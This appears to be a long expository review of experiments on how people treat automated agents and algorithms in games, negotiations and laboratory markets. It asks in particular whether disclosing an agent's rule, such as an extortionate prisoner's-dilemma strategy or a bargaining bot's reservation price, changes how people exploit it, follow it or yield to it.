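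Pita and colleagues came close to comparing observation with disclosure, because they gave students different amounts of information about some of the same policies. Against one policy that allowed for mistakes, 65% of students made choices at least as good for the defender as the policy's design assumed, whether they had seen zero, five or 20 guard placements. Among students given the exact probabilities, the figure was 70%. The measure is coarse and each group had only 40 students, but more information didn't noticeably help students defeat this policy, perhaps because it offered little to exploit.

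People in a one-off encounter cannot learn from play. Yang and colleagues' participants were in a similar position because they received no feedback, yet half of them found the almost unguarded gate from the published odds alone. Publishing the odds therefore lets newcomers exploit a gap they could otherwise find only by luck.

Disclosure can also reveal how an agent acts in rare cases. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent from the earlier example normally pays up to €10 for a box, but pays up to €12 when the warehouse is nearly empty, which happens in one negotiation in 100. A supplier who has completed 20 negotiations has an 82% chance of never having seen this happen. Even a supplier who has seen it might not know why the agent accepted a higher price. A supplier who has read the rule could watch for low stock and then hold out for €12.

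Playing with an agent doesn't reveal how it would respond to moves that nobody tries. A person who always cooperates can't tell an agent that always cooperates from one that plays Grim trigger, which stops cooperating for good after a single defection. The person could find out by defecting once, but would risk ending cooperation permanently. Disclosing the agent's rule tells the person whether exploitation is safe without that risk. But Karpus and colleagues found that many people exploit a machine they merely expect to cooperate, so keeping a rule of always cooperating secret protects the agent's owner only from more cautious people.

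## Following or yielding to an agent whose rule is known

People may follow an agent because its choices reveal something they don't know, or yield to it because it won't change course and resisting would cost them money. For example, a supplier who knows that a retailer's purchasing agent orders more boxes when it forecasts higher sales can follow the agent by stocking up on cardboard when its orders rise. A supplier who accepts €8.50 from an agent that never improves its offer is yielding. Researchers have studied following with computers whose rules they disclosed in full, but they told people much less in the main experiments on yielding.

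### Learning from a computer's choices

When people act in turn, each can learn from earlier choices, which economists call observational learning. In 1992, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that this can soon lead to an information cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own information and copies their predecessors, so observers learn nothing new from further choices.

Grebe, Schmid and Stiehler (2006), in *Do Individuals Recognize Cascade Behavior of Others?*, tested whether people recognize cascade behavior when their predecessors are computers with a known rule. Urn A held three black balls and two white ones, and urn B held two black and three white. One urn was selected at random. Each of 39 participants in Berlin saw a ball from it and the predictions of up to five computers, then predicted which urn it was. Each computer had also seen a ball. It counted that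 ball and the earlier predictions as evidence, predicted the urn that had more evidence in its favor, and relied on its own ball in a tie. Participants read this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

If the first two computers predict A, both must have seen black balls, because the second would have predicted B after seeing a white one. The third computer will then predict A whatever it sees, since even a white ball leaves the count at two black to one white. Its prediction and every later prediction of A are therefore uninformative. A participant who sees a white ball should put the chance of A at 60%, whether two computers have predicted A or five.

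Participants made the correct prediction 97% of the time. But when their own ball contradicted a cascade, the average probability they gave for being right rose from 49% at the start of the cascade to 75% after three more uninformative predictions. The price they would pay for a bet worth €10 if they were right rose from about €4.00 to €6.40. Grebe and colleagues classified 27 of the 39 participants as overvaluing uninformative predictions at least some of the time, and only seven as setting prices that fitted the theory. The pattern was the same among participants who nearly always predicted correctly and had answered every question about the computers correctly at the first attempt.

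The prices are more revealing than the predictions because participants could predict correctly by copying the computers' counting rule, without understanding what the computers' choices meant. Grebe and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the rule taught participants how to predict.

March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, studied a harder version of the task. Participants guessed whether a hidden colour was blue or orange, with a 55% chance of blue. They saw earlier guesses and a ball that matched the hidden colour 57%, 67% or 86% of the time, and they knew which percentage applied. In one experiment, the earlier guesses came from other participants. In another, they came from computers that made the best use of a 67% ball and the guesses before theirs. Each of the 48 participants in the computer experiment had a table showing the computer's guess for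 every ball and every sequence of earlier guesses.

Participants were too reluctant to follow earlier guesses when those guesses came from people. Those whose own ball was of the 57% or 67% type followed less than a third of the time when following gave them a 50% to 55% chance of being right. With the computers, this reluctance disappeared, and participants with these weaker balls usually followed when following gave them the better chance. March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that people had underestimated how much other people's guesses depended on their private information.

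Participants with 86% balls, by contrast, should never have followed the computers, but they did so 23% of the time when the computers' guesses went against their ball by a majority of one, and 53% of the time when the majority was four. The chance that the majority was right rose only from 27% to 30%. When the predecessors were human, participants followed them 7% and 45% of the time, respectively.

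Someone who holds an orange ball that is 86% accurate and sees four computers guess blue can work out how much evidence the guesses provide. The first computer must have seen a blue ball. The second would guess blue whatever it saw, because blue was more likely to begin with, and so would the rest. The four guesses together therefore provide only as much evidence as one blue ball, and the chance of blue is 29%. Someone who took each guess as evidence of a separate blue ball would put it at 77%. The table showed that the second computer would make the same guess with either ball, which was enough information to avoid this mistake.

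Participants did somewhat better in a further experiment with a simpler rule. Each computer always guessed the colour of its own 57% ball, so every guess was informative. When the computers guessing against an 86% ball outnumbered those guessing with it by three, the majority again had about a 30% chance of being right, but participants followed it only 31% of the time. The difference suggests that participants had trouble working out what the more complicated rule implied. They may also have trusted the cleverer computers more.

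These experiments can't show how much disclosure reduced the reluctance to follow, because everyone who saw the computers' guesses also saw the table. Participants might have trusted a computer more than a person even without knowing anything about its rule.

### Guessing an undisclosed rule

People who are given no description of a machine's rule may still act on a guess about how good it is. In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a beauty contest game (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 2025). Three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average won £3, split if there was a tie. If all three are rational and expect the others to be, they choose zero, but people usually choose much higher numbers.

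The students played once against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They knew the two models' names but not their rules. They chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. The share choosing zero rose from 4% to 15%.

Practice may explain part of this, because everyone faced human opponents first. In one session, the human version of this contest was the first task of the experiment. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded that session, the difference in averages was no longer statistically significant. The share choosing zero still rose, from 6% to 17%, but the evidence was only suggestive.

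Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Another four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both now long out of date, and both chose 50. These students' mistake did no harm, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Disclosing the models' choices would have helped only students who had picked 50 or more.

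### A rule that fixes the split

A zero-determinant strategy, which sets the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, gives people a reason to yield. In 2012, Press and Dyson showed that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can use such a strategy to fix how the two sides share the gains from cooperation, whatever the other side does.

Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A program with an extortionate strategy never cooperates after the person has defected. It cooperates with probability 9/13 after both have cooperated, and 7/13 after it has defected and the person has cooperated.

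Let a be the share of rounds in which both sides cooperate, b the share in which only the program does, and c the share in which only the person does. Over a long game, the program cooperates in a + b of the rounds, and its rule makes this equal to (9/13)a + (7/13)c. Rearranging gives 4a + 13b − 7c = 0.

Compared with mutual defection, the person gains an average of 2a + 4b − c points a round and the program gains 2a − b + 4c. Three times the person's gain minus the program's gain is 4a + 13b − 7c, which is zero. The program therefore always gains three times as much as the person:

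program's average − 1 = 3 × (person's average − 1).

If the person averages 1.5 points, for example, the program averages 2.5. The person can change the size of the gains but not how the two sides share them.

A generous zero-determinant strategy has the opposite bias. It ensures that the program falls short of the 3 points from full cooperation by three times as much as the person does. The table gives the average points per round, with the person's first.

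| Person's policy | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 2.23, 0.69 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 |

Always cooperating is the best response to both programs. It leads to equal payoffs with the generous program, but with the extortionate one, people who want to earn as much as possible have to let the program earn almost twice as much as they do. Like other forms of commitment, extortion works for the program's owner only if the program doesn't give in when the person resists.

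### Resisting extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The programs were a strong and a mild version of an extortionate strategy and of a generous one. Participants did not know that their opponent was a computer or what rule it followed. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), which reanalysed the data, they read only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds".

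The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts. But participants cooperated with them only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the participants facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

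Hilbe and colleagues estimate that a participant who cooperated 10% less with the strongly extortionate program lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. They interpret the reduced cooperation as costly punishment, partly because more than half of the participants said concern for equality had affected their decisions. They doubt that participants simply had too little time to learn, since the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

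However, participants could have produced the same result by habitually returning like for like, without any wish to punish. They cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who always copied the opponent's last move would settle into full cooperation with a generous program, which starts by cooperating and always cooperates again after mutual cooperation. With an extortionate program, the same person would eventually reach permanent mutual defection. Cooperation was therefore easier to sustain with the generous programs, even if both kinds were equally hard to understand.

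### Yielding to a known computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used the strong versions of the two programs in a larger experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. Each student played against either an extortionate or a generous program. The researchers also varied the length of the game and whether students knew that their opponent was a computer. Some were told that they would play "a fixed computer program" and others only "a fixed opponent". Both groups knew that the opponent was fixed but had to learn how it behaved by playing, so the difference between them is an effect of disclosing the opponent's identity rather than its policy.

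| Description of the opponent | Rounds | Cooperation with the extortionate program | Program that earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 60 | No clear trend | Generous |
| Fixed opponent | 500 | Fell | Generous |
| Fixed computer program | 60 | No clear trend | No significant difference |
| Fixed computer program | 500 | Rose | Extortionate |

In the long games against a known computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one averaged 2.26. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points a round, more than it could have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

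The extortionate program followed the same rule in both long games, and participants had equally long to learn it. Cooperation rose among those who knew they faced a computer and fell among those who didn't, so time to learn was not enough to make people yield. Each condition had only 32 participants, however.

### Reasons for yielding

Participants who yielded may have worked out that cooperating earned them more. The gradual rise in cooperation fits this explanation, because the best response is hard to find by trial and error. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) show why in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, an earlier report on the long games with a known computer. After a round of mutual cooperation, a person facing the extortionate program can expect 2.08 points from cooperating again and 3.77 from defecting. Defecting also earns more in the current round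 after every other outcome. But after the person defects, the program is certain to defect in the next round. A person has to connect the two rounds to see that defecting earns less overall.

But if people only had to learn this, those who didn't know they faced a computer should have learned it too. Retaliating may have kept them from doing so. Xu and colleagues report that in the long games with a known computer, participants still cooperated 61% of the time after the extortionate program defected. This isn't strictly comparable with the 22% from the German experiment, which covers all four programs and comes from different students and games of a different length. But Wang and colleagues also found, within their own experiment, that participants cooperated more after a defection if they knew the opponent was a computer.

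Participants facing the generous program had no unfair treatment to punish, so their behavior can be compared with that of participants facing the extortionate one. In the last 100 rounds of the long games in which participants knew they were playing a computer, they cooperated with the generous program 72% of the time, about as often as with the extortionate program. There was therefore little sign by then that participants were punishing extortion. Many of those who still defected had probably not found the best response, although Wang and colleagues point out that some may have defected on purpose.

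People may demand less fairness from a machine, which would leave them freer to discover that cooperation pays. Losing the wish to punish and calculating the best response would then be part of the same process.

Another possible explanation is that people retaliate against a human because they hope to change that person's behaviour. Both groups heard that the opponent was fixed, but participants may have found this easier to believe of a computer. Those facing the computer may therefore have stopped retaliating because it was useless, even if they resented the program as much as they would have resented a person. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond similarly to a human who never changed strategy. An experiment could help to answer this by having participants play against a person who visibly had to follow the extortionate rule. If they yielded to that person as readily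 as to a computer, the opponent's inability to change would be the likelier explanation.

Trust in the computer's competence explains the results less well. The extortionate program cooperated in only 44% of rounds. If participants had taken it for an expert and copied it, they would have defected more than half the time, but they cooperated in 68% of rounds. Some may still have given in because they thought a computer would be hard to beat, but we can't tell from their choices alone. In the beauty contest, by contrast, several students said they expected the models to reason well.

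People can also extort other people, so yielding doesn't depend on the opponent being a machine. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* found more extortion when one player had more power than the other. In the experiment reported in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, some players gained more than they would have from full cooperation.

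Neither Hilbe and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues disclosed the extortionate rule, and it is hard to predict what would have happened if they had. Participants who knew that cooperating earns 1.91 points and defecting earns 1 could have cooperated from the start, without hundreds of rounds of practice. The disclosure would also have shown them that the program gets 3.73. Hilbe and colleagues note that this kind of extortion is hard to detect, because the program looks like an ordinary conditional cooperator with a slight bias in its own favour. In bargaining experiments, by contrast, people can see the unequal split when they decide whether to accept a bot's low offer. Disclosing the rule could therefore lead people who care mainly about money to yield sooner, while provoking people who care about fairness to resist. People may also object more to extortion by a deployed agent, because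 a person or firm profits from it. Researchers could test this by disclosing the rule to only some participants and varying whether another person receives the program's earnings.

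## Bargaining with automated negotiators

An offer in a negotiation is easy to judge, unlike extortion in a repeated game, but it seldom reveals how much more the other side would concede. Firms already use software to negotiate. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions chatbots that negotiate prices and terms with Walmart's suppliers, and a bot called Nibble that haggles with customers of the retailer ASOS.

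### The parts of a negotiator's policy

A negotiator's policy has four main parts. The opening demand is the first price the negotiator asks for, and the reservation price is the worst price it will accept. The concession schedule determines how the negotiator moves from the first price towards the second, and the walk-away rule determines when it ends the talks.

Suppose a shop's bot is selling a used laptop that is worth €530 to a buyer. The bot first asks for €500 and lowers the price by €20 each time the buyer refuses. It won't go below its reservation price of €380, and it ends the talks if the buyer refuses that too. The buyer can only accept or refuse each offer.

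A buyer who doesn't know this policy might think that each refusal has a one-in-five chance of ending the talks. At €460, accepting gains the buyer €70, while refusing gives a four-in-five chance of gaining €90, or €72 on average, so the buyer refuses. At €440, accepting gains €90 and refusing gains only €88 on average, so the buyer accepts. A buyer who knows the whole policy refuses six times and pays €380.

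A buyer who knows only the reservation price might do worse than one who knows nothing. If the bot ends the talks after the fourth refusal, nobody can get the laptop for less than €440. The uninformed buyer still buys it at that price, but a buyer who holds out for the reservation price of €380 doesn't get it. Knowing the reservation price would be enough if buyers could make their own offers and the bot accepted any offer of at least €380.

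The shop would have little reason to keep this policy once buyers knew it. Gradual concessions make money because eager or nervous buyers settle early. If everyone knows the schedule, everyone waits for €380. A shop that expected disclosure might therefore set a fixed price above €380. Nervous buyers could gain from this, but patient ones would pay more than before.

### From an aim to a rule

If people know that a negotiator maximizes its earnings, they can sometimes work out the rest of its policy. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, studied how well people do this. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money for up to three rounds, with $5.00 to divide in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third (Camerer and Johnson, 1993, *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*).

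Game theorists solve this game by working backward from the last round, a method called backward induction. In the third round, the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25, because the other player gets nothing by refusing. In the second round, the second player therefore has to offer about $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. In the first round, the first player needs to offer only $1.25 and can keep $3.75.

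Some participants bargained with computers that followed this equilibrium strategy. They knew the computers would try to maximise their own earnings but, as March notes, had only partial information about the strategy. In a 1998 version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues reported average offers of $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to the computers. After participants were taught backward induction, their offers to the computers fell to $1.22.

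People's offers exceeded the equilibrium by 86 cents. Facing a computer with a known aim removed 27 cents of that excess, and instruction removed the rest. Records of which amounts participants looked at also suggest that they had trouble with backward induction. Without instruction, they didn't look at the later rounds in the order, or for as long, as it requires. Johnson and colleagues attribute the generous offers mostly to limited computation and partly to fairness.

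The instruction taught participants to turn the computers' aim into a rule. Simply telling them that the computers would accept $1.25 might have had much the same effect on their offers, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants who received instruction also had some practice by then, which may have helped.

According to March, participants continued to bargain closer to the equilibrium when they moved from computers to human opponents, though the instruction could explain this as easily as the computers could. When trained participants bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11, so trained bargainers evidently couldn't impose the equilibrium on people who didn't expect it.

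Even when people know they are dealing with a machine, they can't be sure how it will act if its rule is unclear. In *Ultimatum Game Behavior in a Social-Preferences Vacuum Chamber*, people knowingly played with computers that copied the behaviour of earlier participants. Their choices stayed far from the selfish equilibrium even towards the end of the experiment, probably because of strategic uncertainty and incomplete learning. Generous offers weren't necessarily a mistake, since a computer that copies human behaviour may refuse a low offer.

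### Programs that never give way

Some negotiators make one demand and never lower it. In Abreu and Gul's (2000) bargaining model, a few such obstinate players give everyone else a reason to imitate them. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in *Bargaining and Reputation*, using computers as the obstinate players. As the theory predicts, some participants copied the computers' demands. Others opened with modest demands that were compatible with the computers' demands.

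Suppose two players have €10 to divide, and some players are computers that always insist on €6. A person who also insists on €6 might pass for a computer, and the other player might settle for €4. Disclosing which players are computers would prevent this bluff, but the computers would still get €6 from anyone who knew their rule and preferred €4 to nothing.

Winter and Zamir (2005), in *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment*, also used programs with fixed strategies. Participants played the ultimatum game among themselves for several rounds before the researchers added computers that made low, moderately low or fair offers. People's behaviour shifted toward that of the computers present. Winter and Zamir see this as support for an evolutionary explanation, in which people adapt to the behaviour around them.

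The computers influenced participants both in the main version, where participants didn't know about them, and in another version, where they did. Knowing about the computers couldn't help responders earn more, since they saw each offer anyway. It could have made a low offer feel less insulting, but any such effect seems to have been small.

*Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing policy disclosure. People played the ultimatum game with another person or an algorithm. Depending on the treatment, the algorithm imitated human behaviour, maximised its gains or came without an explanation. People generally treated all these opponents alike.

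This is more surprising for proposers than for responders. A proposer who thought it through would offer much less to an algorithm that maximises its gains than to one that imitates people and therefore refuses some low offers. Perhaps few proposers made this inference, as in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, or perhaps they made it but still preferred to be fair. Telling proposers the smallest offer each algorithm would accept would help separate these explanations.

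### When the other side has a decision aid

People may react to an algorithm in a negotiation even when a person makes the final decision. In *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*, Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues (2020) had people divide $1 in an ultimatum game. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept. After learning that the proposer could consult a recommendation system, they could change this minimum.

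One group of 105 responders received no further details. A second group of 105 read that the system had learned from 100 earlier bargaining situations by testing every possible offer and choosing the one that earned proposers the most on average.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum before hearing about the system | 41.4 cents | 38.9 cents |
| Average minimum afterwards | 43.8 cents | 41.1 cents |
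| Average size of the change, up or down | 10.2 cents | 4.2 cents |
| Share who thought the system was unfair | 34% | 25% |
| Rejection rate with the original minimums | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Rejection rate with the revised minimums | 27.6% | 24.7% |

The explanation made people change their minimums less. Some people raised theirs and others lowered them, and the average rose by a little over two cents in each group. The share of people who thought the system was unfair was nine points lower in the group with the explanation. Erlei and colleagues conclude that the explanation reduced the sense of unfairness, but with groups of this size, the difference could easily be chance. Everyone heard about a system before revising their minimum, so the chance to reconsider may also have caused some of the changes.

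Responders who demanded more hurt themselves, because proposers chose their offers without seeing the minimum. Raising it couldn't produce a better offer and only made a rejection more likely. Responders' average income fell by two or three cents in both groups.

Responders were also objecting to a system that worked in their favour. It recommended an even split, because proposers who offered less risked a rejection. In the basic version of the experiment, proposers raised their average offer from 41.5 to 45.7 cents once they had access to it. The explanation described how the system had learned but didn't mention that it recommended offering 50 cents. Knowing this might have reassured responders more than the description of its training did.

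Telling responders about the system may also affect proposers. Proposers who knew that responders knew about it changed their offers by 8.3 cents on average, compared with 2.5 cents for proposers who got the same explanation of the system but were not told what responders knew. An owner who has to disclose an algorithm may therefore use it differently.

Outside the laboratory, people who dislike an automated negotiator can often go elsewhere. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 480 participants in which responders chose whether to bargain with another person, a person with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI acting for a human proposer who took no part. Many responders preferred a human opponent to the autonomous AI even when this cost them money. If they avoided the AI because they expected worse offers, publishing its offers might persuade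 some of them to choose it. It would do less to persuade people who objected to bargaining with a machine at all.

### Bargaining with language models

A negotiator can do worse if it is recognised as an AI, whatever its policy. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 participants divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could settle the division by agreeing. Participants saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but every player was human and didn't know their own label. In the terms used earlier, this is an announcement comparison.

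In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. AI-labelled players were also included in slightly fewer agreements (83.5% of rounds, against 88.2%), but Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to the worse terms they received when they were included.

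Each group stayed together for ten rounds, so participants had plenty of chances to see how the supposed AI bargained, but the gap produced by the label showed no clear sign of shrinking. This result doesn't rule out an effect from disclosing a policy, because the supposed AI was a human player with no fixed rule for the others to discover.

The gap was about the same when participants read that the AI was acting for a person. Fu and colleagues likewise found that people didn't offer more to an AI when it had a human beneficiary, although the beneficiary did affect which offers they accepted.

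The experiment took place in Osaka in March 2026, with 78 participants and the language model GPT-5.4. Two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. Each stage of delay reduced the value of the points by 40% for the first player and 60% for the second. By backward induction, the first player should offer 16 points. Participants in that role offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI. When the AI's earnings could go to another participant, they offered it an average of 38.3.

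As responders, participants accepted 85% of offers below 50 points from people and 86% of such offers from the AI. They accepted 98% of these offers from the AI when another participant might receive its earnings. Fu and colleagues suggest that people didn't want to hurt that other participant by refusing. But the instructions said only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so some people may have thought they were helping themselves.

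Other recent studies, summarised by Fu and colleagues, suggest that people don't always bargain harder with machines. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, but rejected favourable ones less often. In consumer negotiations, Shen and Jin (2024) found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when facing an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. A seller whose bot was no better informed could still benefit from this belief, and disclosing the bot's rule would then help buyers resist its offers.

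People can also gain from an AI negotiator they can't identify. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game, each player could privately let a language model take a turn for them. The model's proposals were good for both sides, and players who traded without its help gained 21.6% more. Nobody could see which proposals came from the model, so the experiment can't show whether people would have turned down the same trades if they had been labelled as the AI's.

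### What a negotiator's instructions would reveal

No published experiment appears to have let people read the instructions of the language model they were bargaining with. The human experiments described here varied whether the opponent was an AI, who received its earnings or, at most, what kind of algorithm it was. Fu and colleagues named the model but didn't show participants its instructions.

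Showing participants the prompt might not have helped much. It gave the model the rules, its role and the offers so far, but no bargaining strategy. Yet GPT-5.4 behaved very regularly, opening with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. A summary of the agent's past behaviour would have disclosed more of its policy than the prompt would.

Even that summary would have been useful only to participants in the proposer role. A responder who refused 40 points could get at most 100 in the next stage, where each point was worth only 0.4, so refusing could never earn more than accepting. A proposer needed to know the smallest offer the AI would accept. The AI refused about 15% of participants' opening offers, and participants had no way to know which ones in advance.

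Fu and colleagues separately measured how often the model accepted each possible offer from 0 to 100, asking it 100 times per offer. Showing these acceptance rates to half of a new group of proposers would directly test policy disclosure. If those proposers offered less than the others and still reached agreement, disclosure would have helped them and left the AI with a smaller share. They might instead offer more if they learned that the model refused offers they had expected it to accept.

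The model's behaviour may also depend on the information it has about the person. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI distribute the pie?*, found that language models acting as proposers in the ultimatum game gave up a large share of the total payoff, and an even larger share when the responder was human. A table of the model's offers to other machines would therefore mislead people about its policy towards them.

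A firm's prompt would probably contain a minimum price, and a buyer who read it would be in a similar position to the buyer who knows the laptop bot's limit. But a language model doesn't always keep to its limit. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a model buying an item worth 41.4 to it agreed to pay 55.

An agent's results don't reveal its policy either, so they tell people little about how to bargain with it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, language models and rule-based programs play a chip-trading game in separate groups. In the version with three colours of chip, people and the better language model did about equally well, achieving 59% and 62% of the possible gains. But the model proposed cautious trades that other models usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked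 fair and were refused more often.

The rule-based programs did best, with up to 80% of the possible gains, but a person who knew their rule could have misled them. The programs assumed that players accept any trade that benefits them. Suppose a program offers five red chips for eight green ones, and each green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. If the other player refuses to give up $4 in green chips, the program infers that a red chip is worth at most 80 cents to them. A player who values it at 90 cents could refuse on purpose and hope for a cheaper offer. The main risk is that the third player takes the trade first. No people played against these programs, so we don't know whether they would have found this strategy.

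### Knowing the other side's limit

Negotiations between language models provide a contrast, though not evidence about people. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of the same model bargained over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each round, both named a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price at least matched the seller's. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's exact reservation price, while the other knew only a range for its opponent's.

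With all five models, the informed side got less than half of the gains, although related theory predicts that it will take most of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, for example, the seller got 48% when both sides had full information, but 29% when only the seller was given the buyer's limit.

The opening offers help explain this. Uninformed models often opened with a price the other side could never have accepted, while informed models made more moderate opening offers and conceded more. Suppose a seller's limit is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.40. A seller who knows both limits asks for at most $2.40, but an uninformed buyer might open at $1.30. If they then meet halfway, the price is $1.85, and the buyer gets nearly all the gains.

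A person who learned a bot's reservation price could make the same mistake by treating the limit as an opening offer and then conceding. But a person facing the laptop bot has no reason to concede, because they know it will come down to €380 on its own. How much a disclosed limit helps a person therefore depends partly on whether they also know how the agent reaches it.

### What negotiators can safely reveal

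Two sides that keep all their priorities secret can also miss terms that both would prefer. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) point out that both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the side that discloses risks being exploited. For example, a buyer who urgently needs a web domain will hide the deadline, since the seller could use it to hold out for more money.

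The danger is largely gone once the two sides have agreed on a price. In an experiment with 344 people, Yang and Nyarko had pairs negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a new agreement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The proposals seldom changed the price and mostly added other terms. People who had this help were also more satisfied with their final agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale.

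The participants disclosed their own interests to a neutral model rather than learning an opponent's policy, but the same timing could work for an automated negotiator. The shop's bot could keep its reservation price secret while haggling over the laptop and then, once the price was settled, reveal that the shop would include a charger in exchange for later delivery.

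## Laboratory markets with algorithmic traders

People in a financial market trade with many others, often without knowing which of them are machines, whereas a person in a negotiation deals with one agent and sees its offers. Traders' gains and losses depend on what all the others will pay later, so telling people about an algorithm can change how they treat one another as well as how they treat the algorithm. Economists have studied this in hybrid markets, where people and algorithms trade with each other.

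### The double auction and the bubble experiment

Most of these experiments use a continuous double auction, which resembles trading on a stock exchange. Traders can post a bid (an offer to buy at a certain price) or an ask (an offer to sell) at any time. A trade happens when someone accepts a posted offer. Traders usually can't see whether an offer came from a person or a program.

In the simplest laboratory markets, each buyer has a fixed value for the goods and each seller a fixed cost. Disclosure can do little to improve such a market. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran one using only programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. According to a survey by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, these programs achieved 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as people do.

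Prices stray from an asset's value much more easily when traders can resell what they buy. In the standard bubble experiment, introduced by Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams in 1988, people trade an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of rounds and then becomes worthless. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, used a version with six traders and 15 one-minute rounds. Each trader started with four units of the asset and 720 points in cash. At the end of every round, each unit paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 points with equal probability, an average of 24. A unit's fundamental value, the expected total of its remaining dividends, was therefore 15 × 24 = 360 points in the first round and fell by 24 each round. Participants had a printed table of these values.

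The price usually starts below the asset's fundamental value, rises far above it and crashes towards the end, even though everyone knows what the asset is worth. Economists call the gap between price and fundamental value mispricing.

Confusion causes some of the mispricing, because few people have encountered an asset that loses value on a schedule. In one experiment, mispricing shrank a great deal when the instructions called the asset the stock of "a depletable gold mine". But people who understand the asset perfectly may also overpay if they think others will pay even more. Suppose someone buys a unit for 300 points in round 5, when it is worth 264. Including the dividend, they gain 44 points on average if they can resell it for 320 in round 6, but lose 36 if everyone in that round trades at the fundamental value of 240. Whether to buy therefore depends on how the other traders will behave,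 and disclosing a trader's rule gives people information about that.

Information about other people can have a large effect on mispricing. Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014) trained participants thoroughly in how the asset's value falls. Mispricing was much smaller when participants knew that everyone else had received the same training. Without that knowledge, it was as large as among untrained participants.

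### Five computers that trade at fundamental value

In *It is not just confusion!*, Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017) replaced the other traders with computers to remove uncertainty about what those traders would do. At the University of Tsukuba in Japan, 72 people traded in groups of six, while 101 others each traded in a market with five computers. The asset paid 12 points in each of ten periods, so its fundamental value fell from 120 points to 12. People in the computer markets read that each computer would offer to buy and sell at the asset's current fundamental value in every period.

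Market prices couldn't show how this information affected people, because five computers trading at fundamental value nearly always held the price there. Akiyama and colleagues instead compared the forecasts for all ten periods that participants made before trading began. The median participant's forecasts missed fundamental value by an average of 38 points in the all-human markets and 21 points in the computer markets, a reduction of 46%.

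This difference must come from what people read, because it appeared before the computers started trading. But people read both that the other traders were machines and how the machines would trade. Farjam and Kirchkamp point out that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two facts. Another group that knew only that it faced five computers would have separated them.

These participants still had a forecast error of 21 points, even though they had a table of the asset's value and knew that five of the six traders would trade at exactly those values. They could have made almost perfect forecasts by copying the table. As with Grim trigger, many people knew the rule but didn't work out what followed from it.

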